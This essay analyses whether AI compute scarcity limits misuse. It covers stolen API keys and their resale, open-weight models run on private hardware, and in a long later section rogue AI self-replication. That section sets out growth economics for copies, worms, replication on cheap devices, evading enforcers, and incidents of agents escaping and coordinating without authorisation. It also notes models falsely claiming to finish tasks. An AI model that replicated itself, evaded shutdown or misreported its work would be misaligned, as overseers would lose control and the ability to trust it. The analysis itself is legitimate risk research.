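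Price could matter if the only useful answers came from extremely long reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost $3,000 per puzzle at its highest compute setting. At that price, a hundred answers would cost $300,000, which would stop most individuals but not a government or a wealthy group. Even for individuals, the barrier would last only until answers of the same quality became cheaper.

Safeguards such as Fable 5's block on high-risk biology are a more serious obstacle, but they have to work much better against weapons advice than against fraud. A filter that stops 99% of scam conversations prevents most of the harm, but one that stops 99% of requests for weapons advice may still let a persistent person get the one answer they need. Repeated requests are as likely to attract attention here as in hacking, however. Safeguards also work only on the models that have them.

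An attacker must then obtain materials and equipment and do the work. Puri points out that even if a model could supply the structure of a virus, somebody would still need a laboratory to make it. He suggests identifying and guarding the raw materials and datasets that attacks require. Attackers also need practical skill. In the 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

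Much of the worry about dangerous advice is that a good AI adviser might lower the skill barrier by helping people find their mistakes. More expensive tokens would do little to prevent that. A person without the right training may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one until they have tried it, and testing a wrong answer that cost 30 cents can waste a month in the laboratory.

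## Stolen compute and models run on private hardware

Criminals can get inference without buying it. Some use other people's accounts, and others download open-weight models and run them on machines they control. Both practices weaken the scarcity argument's third premise, that the shortage falls on harmful uses, because high prices don't deter people who charge them to someone else, and AI companies can't ration models they don't host.

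### Stolen accounts

A program that uses a model over the internet identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. Whoever has the key can use the model, and the account's owner gets the bill. Security firms call the theft of this access LLMjacking. In 2024, MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reported an estimate that a theft could cost the victim up to $100,000 a day.

Two years later, investigators were seeing thefts of that size. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. In one case, thieves made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used.

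Small customers have lost a lot too. Tom's Hardware describes a developer named Davies who had set a budget of about $7 and woke up to an $18,000 bill, and another customer who normally spent $180 a month but ended up owing $82,314. Thieves also hijack companies' AI servers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, tracked a campaign in which they sold access to the hijacked servers through an online marketplace.

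GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour to run in AISI's hacking test. At that rate, $100,000 a day pays for about 380 agents running around the clock, which is enough for a criminal gang. A campaign with 10,000 agents would cost $2.6 million a day, so thieves would have to drain $100,000 a day from each of 26 accounts at once and keep replacing the accounts as their owners noticed. Theft can therefore supply small and medium-sized operations much more easily than very large ones.

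### What stolen access sells for

Many thieves resell the stolen access. One service in Google's investigation left a single victim with almost $1 million in model costs and charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. Running one GPT-6.2 Astra agent nonstop for a month would cost around $8,000 at the rate above, so $60 would be a discount of more than 99% if use was truly unlimited. But customers may not have received what they paid for. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that such resellers sometimes pass customers' requests to inferior models.

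Discounts of 70% to 90% off subscription prices are also common, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), which describes research by the identity-security company Okta. With the same discounts on tokens, the $168 break-in from AISI's test would cost between $17 and $50. If resale prices rise in proportion to official prices, official prices would have to more than triple before a buyer with a 70% discount paid today's official price.

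Much of this trade has little to do with serious harm. Unit 42 found that many buyers are developers looking for cheap access, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that some are in China, where the leading American models aren't available. But some of the access is used for crime. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums.

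The best-documented legal case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) names four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as the main developers of tools for getting around the safeguards on AI services. It says members of the group got into the services with customers' credentials. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one of the four controlled stolen keys to its Azure cloud service. A court let Microsoft seize a website connected to the group, and the company was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad, according to The Record. If the allegations are right, the group had both stolen compute and a way to get around the models' refusals. Theft alone provides only the compute, because the AI company still runs the model and can block dangerous requests.

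Resellers also get inference by signing up under false identities and collecting the free credits that companies offer new customers. Kirk found one such service with nearly 900 active users. This supply probably shrinks in a shortage, since a company with no spare capacity has little reason to offer free credits.

### How long a theft lasts

Unit 42 responded to cases in which thieves had connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the victims owed nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the theft. Many AI providers set no default limit on use and send the bill later. According to Index.vn, Google first charged Davies at 10 in the evening, and the email warning that he was over budget came eleven and a half hours later. That is long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in AISI's test, which took a little over five hours. Even a prompt warning can come too late.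 In one CrowdStrike case cited by Shivam (2026), nearly 200,000 requests arrived in two minutes.

Scarcity makes stolen access more valuable. Kirk and Unit 42 link the growth of the trade to the high price of the best models. During the worst of the shortage, a large customer's account presumably also came with capacity that a new customer couldn't buy at any price. But owners have more reason to watch an expensive account.

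Suppose a company caps its account at $1,000 a day and tokens cost $10 per million. A thief can take 100 million tokens a day. If the price doubles, the cap stops the thief at 50 million, so whoever uses the stolen tokens can do half as much. A reseller who charges a fixed fraction of the official price still earns as much from the account as before. Without a cap, the thief could still take 100 million tokens and sell them for twice as much. Scarcity therefore limits what people can do with stolen accounts only where spending caps work, and they don't always work, since Davies' bill went far past a $1,400 cap.

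Resellers also attract attention because they run up enormous bills. The $168 for a single break-in would be about 0.3% of a company's $50,000 monthly AI bill, so probably nobody would notice it. For crimes of that size, theft almost removes price as an obstacle, and better monitoring by owners would do little to change that.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An owner can cut off a thief's access to stolen compute by closing the account, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. Any protection therefore has to come from the open-weight lag, which is the time open-weight models take to match frontier models.

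Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. For example, Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6. GPT-5 fell just short of that score in August 2025 with 150, and Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score in November with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Any single comparison is rough, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

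From January to May 2026, open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points), according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch AI had found a three-month lag in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson note that the true gap is larger, because AI companies have models they haven't released. Those models matter much less for misuse than for judging who is ahead in AI development, since most criminals can't use them.

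In hacking, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for cyber skills and finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on short tasks and just under seven on simulated networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber skills, but six months behind overall, so it isn't settled that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other areas.

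GLM-5.3 is already good enough to be dangerous. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that it could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each working attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and Firefox has 200 million users. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple methods in 64% to 100% of their tests.

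Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview may slightly overrate GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was released in August, and six or seven months before that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can carry out the same kinds of attack but fails more often.

Open-weight models can also be far cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network as the others. But on the shorter tasks that both DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek's cost 28 cents per task and Opus cost $12.50. Someone who can make do with the abilities of half a year ago may therefore pay a small fraction of the price,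 even without buying hardware.

### One graphics card or a whole server

A 35-billion-parameter model stored at four bits (half a byte) per parameter takes up 17.5 gigabytes. It fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, leaving some room for the text the model is working on.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a consumer card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists the measures as two exam-style tests, a combined index from Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where users vote between answers. On the Capabilities Index, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 144.9 in February 2026, slightly below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025. That suggests a more recent lag of around ten months, although this is a rough estimate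 from one pair of models. Small models may well be further behind on long agent tasks, which exam questions and user votes hardly test.

A trillion-parameter model that takes up 500 gigabytes needs a server. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for the KV caches. A conversation of 25,000 tokens takes 875 megabytes, so about 160 conversations would fit, though each would be slow if they all ran at once. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour, the server would cost $18.80 an hour, or about $13,700 a month. A new one has typically cost around $300,000, roughly two years' rent, and needs about 10 kilowatts of power and serious cooling.

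A fraud ring or a government could afford this, but most individuals couldn't, and the best open-weight models are getting bigger. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter that is 1.4 terabytes, the same figure Forkast gives. Holding the model would take three of these servers, at about $56 an hour. Anyone renting them competes for chips with everyone else, so a shortage like the one in spring 2026 does affect misuse in this case.

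### Slow machines and expensive memory

A cheaper way to run a large model is to keep it in a workstation's ordinary memory, which is much slower than the memory on an AI chip. The slower speed matters less for a model like Kimi K2.6, which uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. For one user, the machine must read 16 gigabytes per token. (A provider serving hundreds of users at once needs nearly all the parameters, since processing each user's text requires different ones.) If the memory delivers 400 gigabytes per second, the workstation can generate at most 25 tokens per second, or 2.16 million a day.

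At that speed, the 2.5 billion tokens of output for the million fraudulent conversations in the earlier example would take more than three years. A task that takes a skilled person 20 hours would take between one and nine days, if the model used 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of human work, as GPT-5 did. If someone seeking advice on a weapon asked 100 questions a day and each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the machine would need only a little over two hours a day to write the answers, plus the time to read the questions. Slow hardware would therefore largely prevent mass fraud with a large model, but it would only delay a patient hacker and would do almost nothing to limit dangerous advice.

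Smaller models don't have this problem. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so even an ordinary gaming card can run it quickly. At 100 tokens per second each, ten cards could generate the million conversations in about a month, or less if each card handled several conversations at once. The shortage of data-centre chips therefore does little to limit fraud that can be done with a small model.

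The rise in memory prices in 2026 made private hardware more expensive, but the cost is spread over the life of the machine. If the workstation costs $10,000, half of it for memory, then a tripling of memory prices would raise the cost to $20,000, or about $18 a day over three years, before electricity. This could deter a hobbyist or a poor student who wants to do harm. It would hardly affect a criminal business, and anyone who bought the machine earlier pays nothing extra.

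### Removing hacking skills before release

Developers can also make an open-weight model less useful to criminals before they publish it. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, amid growing fears that AI would speed up hacking (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and tried to preserve the model's general programming ability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting security flaws, the filtered model scored 81% and an unfiltered version scored 90.5%.

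The predecessor had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of a model's hacking ability is probably the same as its programming ability, which Moonshot's customers want.

Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and users can often remove the refusals easily. If the model never learned the skill, someone has to teach it, which for a model with around 3 trillion parameters takes suitable data and many chips. A shortage of training compute, rather than inference compute, would be a real obstacle to that. But few attackers would bother while they can download GLM-5.3 instead, so filtering won't protect much unless the other leading open-weight developers do it too.

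## Whether a self-copying AI could pay for its own compute

People who steal inference or run models at home usually have other sources of money. An AI running copies of itself without human control would have nobody to pay for its compute, so whether it could keep running might depend on the price of inference.

### METR's model of rogue replication

METR examined this possibility in a November 2024 research note. In its scenario, the weights of a capable model first leave the developer's control, whether because someone steals them, the developer publishes them, or the model copies them out itself. Agents running on those weights then earn money, spend it on hardware for more copies, and hide well enough that the authorities can't shut them down. The first step has already happened with open-weight models such as GLM-5.3.

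METR's researchers first expected revenue and chips to be decisive barriers, but changed their minds after examining each more closely. They estimated that capturing 5% of the market for business email fraud, the kind of impersonation used against Ubiquiti, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Chips also looked obtainable. An AI isn't a legal person and can't simply open a business account with a cloud company, but it might use a shell company or buy gaming cards in shops. It could also spread its hardware over many small sites that would be hard to find.

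METR's researchers disagreed about whether a population of rogue AIs would ever reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That is less than 0.07% of the world's AI computing power, so the physical supply of chips wouldn't prevent it. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per chip-hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $206 million a year, which is roughly what METR thought a 5% share of email fraud would bring in. The chips could hold about 200,000 conversations of 25,000 tokens each with a model like Kimi K2.6, though the agents would be slow if they all ran at once.

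### Income, rent and growth

Suppose the copies run on rented chips, and each chip-hour brings in a certain income after every expense except rent. The copies pay for each month in advance, using the previous month's income. They first renew the chips they have, then spend the surplus on new ones. If income and rent per chip-hour stay the same, then

chips after n months = starting chips × (income ÷ rent)ⁿ

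The number of chips grows if income is higher than rent and shrinks if it is lower. The table starts with 100 chips and compares the H100 rents of October 2025 ($1.70 an hour) and March 2026 ($2.35). The incomes are made up.

| Income per chip-hour | Monthly growth at $1.70 | Months to 10,000 chips | Monthly growth at $2.35 | Months to 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 18% | 28 | –15% | Never |
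| $3 | 76% | 8 | 28% | 19 |
| $5 | 194% | 4.3 | 113% | 6.1 |
| $20 | 1,076% | 1.9 | 751% | 2.2 |

Scarcity can stop a population of copies that barely covers its costs. With an income of $2, the rise in rents turns growth into decline, and only 14 of the 100 chips are left after a year. Scarcity hardly affects a population that earns many times its rent. With an income of $20, the same rise delays the copies by about a week.

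The terms of the rental can matter more than the price. If the owner of the chips requires a two-month deposit on top of the first month's rent, each new chip costs three times as much up front. A population earning $5 and paying $2.35 then grows by 38% a month instead of 113%, and takes over 14 months to reach 10,000 chips. When on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, a population that depended on them couldn't have grown until more became available, however much it earned.

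Nobody has measured what a rogue copy would earn, but it may not need to earn much. An H100 costs $2.35 an hour and has room for about 20 conversations with Kimi K2.6, so each agent would have to earn only 12 cents an hour to cover the chip. If the chip can run only five agents at a useful speed, that rises to 47 cents. Those are the averages needed across all copies, including any that earn nothing.

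An agent that depends on a commercial model would have to earn much more than one running an efficient open-weight model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses agents that spread without taking any weights, which are very large files and difficult to steal. Such an agent would copy only its instructions and memory, and keep sending requests to an AI company's model through an account the company could close. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cost in AISI's hacking test, each copy would need to earn about $8,000 a month. Higher token prices therefore threaten this kind of replicator more than higher chip rents threaten copies of an efficient open-weight model.

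### When the income runs out

The formula assumes that the ten-thousandth chip earns as much as the first, which is unlikely for email fraud. By Puri's high estimate, the text for the $46 million Ubiquiti fraud would cost $6,250 at Claude Fable 5's prices. A few chips could therefore write all the emails a rogue population could use, and the copies running on the other chips would need another source of income. As more copies compete for the same victims, the average income per chip falls until it equals the rent, and the population stops growing.

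If email fraud brought in $200 million a year and the copies had no other income, they could rent about 13,400 H100s at $1.70 an hour or 9,700 at $2.35. A 38% rise in rents would thus cut the largest population they could support by 28%. That limit would stay lower for as long as rents stayed high, even if the copies had made enormous profits when there were few of them. This might explain some of the disagreement about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because that is close to the most this income could rent. Copies that could also do legitimate remote work, or find and sell software flaws, could grow further.

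Legitimate companies could also outbid the copies for chips. If businesses get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, as SemiAnalysis estimates, rising rents would price out copies that earn only twice their rent first. Established companies can also sign long contracts and borrow against future income, which a rogue AI would find difficult.

However, the copies would need only a very small part of the market, so they wouldn't have to outbid everyone. With no staff or shareholders to pay, they could run indefinitely on income that only just covered their computing, whereas a start-up in that position would soon close. In 2026, compute rents rose by less than half over the periods SemiAnalysis and Parekh covered. That would have priced out copies that had been earning slightly more than their rent, but not those earning twice their rent.

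Human criminals may be tougher competition than legitimate companies. They can use the same open-weight models to defraud the same victims, and they already have bank accounts and accomplices. They can also cover an AI operation's losses in a bad month with money from elsewhere. A population of rogue AIs would probably do best where it didn't compete with human criminals, or where one was willing to help it.

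### From component tasks to whole copies

A copy that could earn enough would still have to carry out every other step of replication. *AISI's RepliBench*, published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure these abilities separately. It divided replication into getting the weights, getting money or compute, installing a working copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running outside human control. The 20 groups of tasks ranged from sending a bitcoin payment to setting up networked copies that could make further copies.

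The best of the seven models had a better than even chance of solving each of 15 of the 20 task groups at least once in ten tries, but only nine in their hardest versions. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed a simple identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake identity card. They also had trouble setting up copies that would last.

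AISI cautioned that passing all the component tasks wouldn't prove that a model could replicate from start to finish. The scores may have been too low, because some models claimed to have done tasks they hadn't attempted, or noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

These results are old. In December 2025, AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that two leading models scored above 60% on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5% for models in 2023. AISI still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

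Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, combined several of these steps. The researchers told an agent to break into another machine, install model weights there and start a working copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, succeeded in about 5%, according to The Decoder.

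The closed models couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A copy made by Opus 4.6 therefore has Qwen's abilities rather than those of Opus. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, running on a single Nvidia A100 (a data-centre chip from 2020), copied itself in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen, with 122 billion parameters, did so in 6% to 19%. A chain of copies that began with Opus 4.6 would probably succeed less often after the first generation.

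Palisade had planted flaws in the target machines. Real networks often have stronger protection, such as security monitoring (Euronews, 2026). Suppose a copy can attack 20 machines before someone removes it, and one machine in ten has a flaw it could use. With a 33% success rate on the flawed machines, each copy makes an average of 0.66 new copies and the population dies out. At 81%, each makes 1.6 and the population grows. A copy running on slower hardware would also attack fewer machines before being removed, so it would make fewer new copies.

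### Machines that cost no rent

Palisade's agents didn't pay for the machines they took over. The growth formula doesn't apply to such machines, because copies that pay no rent don't need income to spread. Their growth depends on how quickly they can find machines and break into them.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and tested how far it would get on an isolated network of 33 servers, workstations and smart devices. They had put a common security flaw in every machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so software updates could stop them. This one worked out an attack for each target, using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip.

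In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. This is equivalent to doubling about every 38 hours, compared with every four weeks for rented chips that earn $5 and cost $2.35. The worm also read published warnings about three flaws made public after the model's training had ended, and used those flaws to attack. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%, which suggests that the worm spread as far as it did partly by retrying.

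Guan and colleagues conclude that the attacker's marginal cost per infection is zero, because the victims supply the computing. But the worm's compute is still limited. Most office computers and smart devices can't run its model, so the copies on them have to send their queries to an infected machine with a suitable graphics chip. If a company has 1,000 computers and only two such chips, the worm can infect many of the computers, but the two chips limit how fast it can run its model. Scarce chips can therefore slow a self-copying AI even when it pays nothing for compute. The price of the chips matters only if owners guard expensive ones better.

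Smaller models could avoid that bottleneck by running on the cheap devices themselves. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, using hardware such as off-brand Android TV boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many of the separate steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them.

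GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, which left out some of the security steps, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. GLM-5.2 is far too big for a TV box, but Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think replicators that carry their own weights could follow soon after, though the number of copies might take days to double.

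A rough calculation shows why such a population would be slow. A 9-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter takes up 4.5 gigabytes. A device that can hold the model and read its memory at 10 gigabytes per second can generate about two tokens per second, or 190,000 a day. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, so at that rate one device would do between 11 minutes and two hours of that work a day. A million devices could still match the output of 24,000 to 240,000 people working eight-hour days, but only on tasks that a very small model can manage.

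### Staying hidden

A population of AI copies can grow if it earns more than it spends and nobody tries to stop it. If the authorities, cloud companies or owners keep shutting copies down, the surplus also has to replace those losses. In the rental example with an income of $3 per chip-hour, enforcers would have to remove 43% of the chips each month to halt growth at a rent of $1.70, but only 22% at $2.35. With an income of $20, the figures are 91% and 88%. When scarcity raises rents, it therefore makes copies with thin margins much easier to stop but makes little difference for very profitable ones.

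Running more copies also makes them easier to find. Ten thousand chips in servers of eight would make 1,250 servers, each of which needs an account or a building and gives an investigator another chance to notice something odd. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so an investigator who learns to recognise one copy could use that to find others. METR's idea of many small, hidden sites limits the loss when one site is found, but it does little to stop investigators from using what they learn there to find the rest.

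Agents don't yet seem especially good at staying hidden. METR (2026) reported in June that they were significantly weaker at tasks needing strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra later that year also found little progress in evading detection. A replicator that earns money by fraud will also have its victims and their banks looking for it.

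A self-copying AI may be able to hide more easily on cheap household devices than on rented servers. Few people check what their TV box is doing, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. Zhou and Freeman point out that no one could switch off a population of copies on such devices from one central place. As quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), they advise making devices harder to attack but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

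### Real cases so far

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of an AI paying for a growing number of its own copies with money it earned. In May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told *Futurism* ("Be Fruitful and Multiply") that, as far as he knew, nobody had released malware that copied itself using a local language model. Experts quoted in *Live Science* ("AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds") were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI getting out of control on its own.

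The closest known case is probably OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The agents escaped and took over other people's machines, as a rogue replicator would have to. But OpenAI paid for their compute, so the incident provides no evidence about whether they could have paid for it themselves.

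Anthropic has had smaller incidents in its own hacking tests. It disclosed three in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in transcripts that its first search had missed. That incident happened in January, so Anthropic took at least six months to notice it, despite having a full record of the model's actions. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

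## How fast AI gets cheaper and how long a cost barrier lasts

The price of running AI at any given level of performance keeps falling, so a self-copying AI that can't pay for its chips this year may be able to next year. Likewise, a fraud that loses money now may become profitable, and a research project that only a government can afford may become affordable to others. The scarcity argument's fourth premise, that the scarcity lasts long enough to matter, therefore depends on how fast this price falls.

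### Thirteenfold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, is the most detailed recent measurement of how fast AI gets cheaper. It uses five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For different dates since 2023, Roodman and Emberson worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score, whether by switching to another model, having it reason less or giving it fewer tokens. A sensible criminal would also choose the cheapest option that works, so the price they measured is close to the one that matters for misuse.

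On average, the cost fell about 47% per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold drop per year. The decline was slower on the games, at 39% to 43% per quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster on mathematics, at 50% to 52% (16- to 19-fold).

Individual cases vary much more than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop in cost, or roughly 80-fold a year.

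Prices also fall fastest when an ability is new. The cost of reaching a given score drops 66% per quarter at first (75-fold a year), but only 32% per quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors reach it.

Costs can also fall very unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A cost barrier that seems stable can therefore disappear within months.

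### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's previous estimate, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), gave a much wider range. It tracked the price per token of models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks. The price fell 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The fastest drops had all come in the most recent year, so Epoch AI warned that they might not continue.

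Price per token is misleading if newer models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) therefore multiplies price by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. By this measure, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Here too, the cost fell faster at higher levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

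More recent estimates differ widely. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) used measured costs per task and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. But Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated that list prices per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

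| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Price per token at fixed milestones | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to complete a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | 30-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token, all models | 1.7-fold |

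Zhu's figure is so much lower partly because it covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones that a careful buyer would avoid. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two fixed levels of ability, and even that price fell only 1.6-fold a year for one level and 2.3-fold for the other. Both levels had become common by July 2026, when 268 models were above the lower one and 258 above the higher one, up from 14 and 7 in January 2025. The slow decline may be another case of prices falling more slowly once a level of ability is old.

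Zhu couldn't establish any decline in the cost of a completed task. The token counts for that calculation came from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models on the cheapest frontier in the Epoch AI study. Zhu concludes that the data can't be used to test the 13-fold figure. For someone who can switch to the cheapest adequate model, 13-fold is probably more accurate than 1.7-fold, but a cautious forecaster should also consider a figure of about threefold.

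### Chips, software, smaller models and margins

To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any hosting company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing. If the price of all models falls faster than the price of open-weight ones, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues then divided out the fall in the cost of hardware, and attributed the rest to better models and software. The factors multiply to give the total:

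| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner profit margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Cheaper computing from chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total yearly fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

These estimates are rough. The 90% interval for the 3.2-fold figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the contribution of chips at 1.3-fold rather than 1.4-fold.

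The figure for chips is consistent with their longer history. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness therefore improved about 1.5-fold a year over nine years.

Better serving software gets more work out of the same chips. Providers can store a model's parameters at lower precision, use speculative decoding, and let new requests join a batch as soon as others finish. Together, these techniques may let a chip serve five to ten times as many requests as it could three years ago, an increase of 1.7 to 2.2 times each year.

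Developers have also learned to get the same ability from smaller models. Xiao, Cai, Zhao and colleagues described a "densing law" in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, under which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months, or falls about elevenfold a year. That is much faster than the roughly threefold gain from models and software in the table, probably in part because a small model often needs to write a long chain of reasoning to match a large one. If a model has a tenth of the parameters but writes three times as many tokens, the computation per answer falls only about threefold.

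### What continues during a shortage

A chip shortage can stop hardware from getting cheaper and even make it more expensive, as the rise in rents in 2026 showed. It also lets AI companies keep higher margins, because customers have few alternatives. But a company can still improve its software or replace a large model with a small one, and a shortage gives it more reason to, since every saving frees chips for other customers. With only these software and model improvements, the price of answering science questions would have fallen 3.2-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold.

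A severe chip shortage might also slow the development of efficient models. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and many small models are trained on large amounts of text generated by a bigger model, which also takes chips. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, when on-demand chips were hardest to rent, though the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a fall of 17% or a rise of 32%. But nearly all the index's decline in 2025 came in months when new models entered the market, with half of it in February and September. Prices of existing models barely moved. The flat half-year in 2026 may therefore mean only that few cheap models appeared. GPT-5.6 Luna came out at the end of that period, and in the autumn Anthropic's token prices fell by half even as rents for some of Nvidia's chips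 rose by half.

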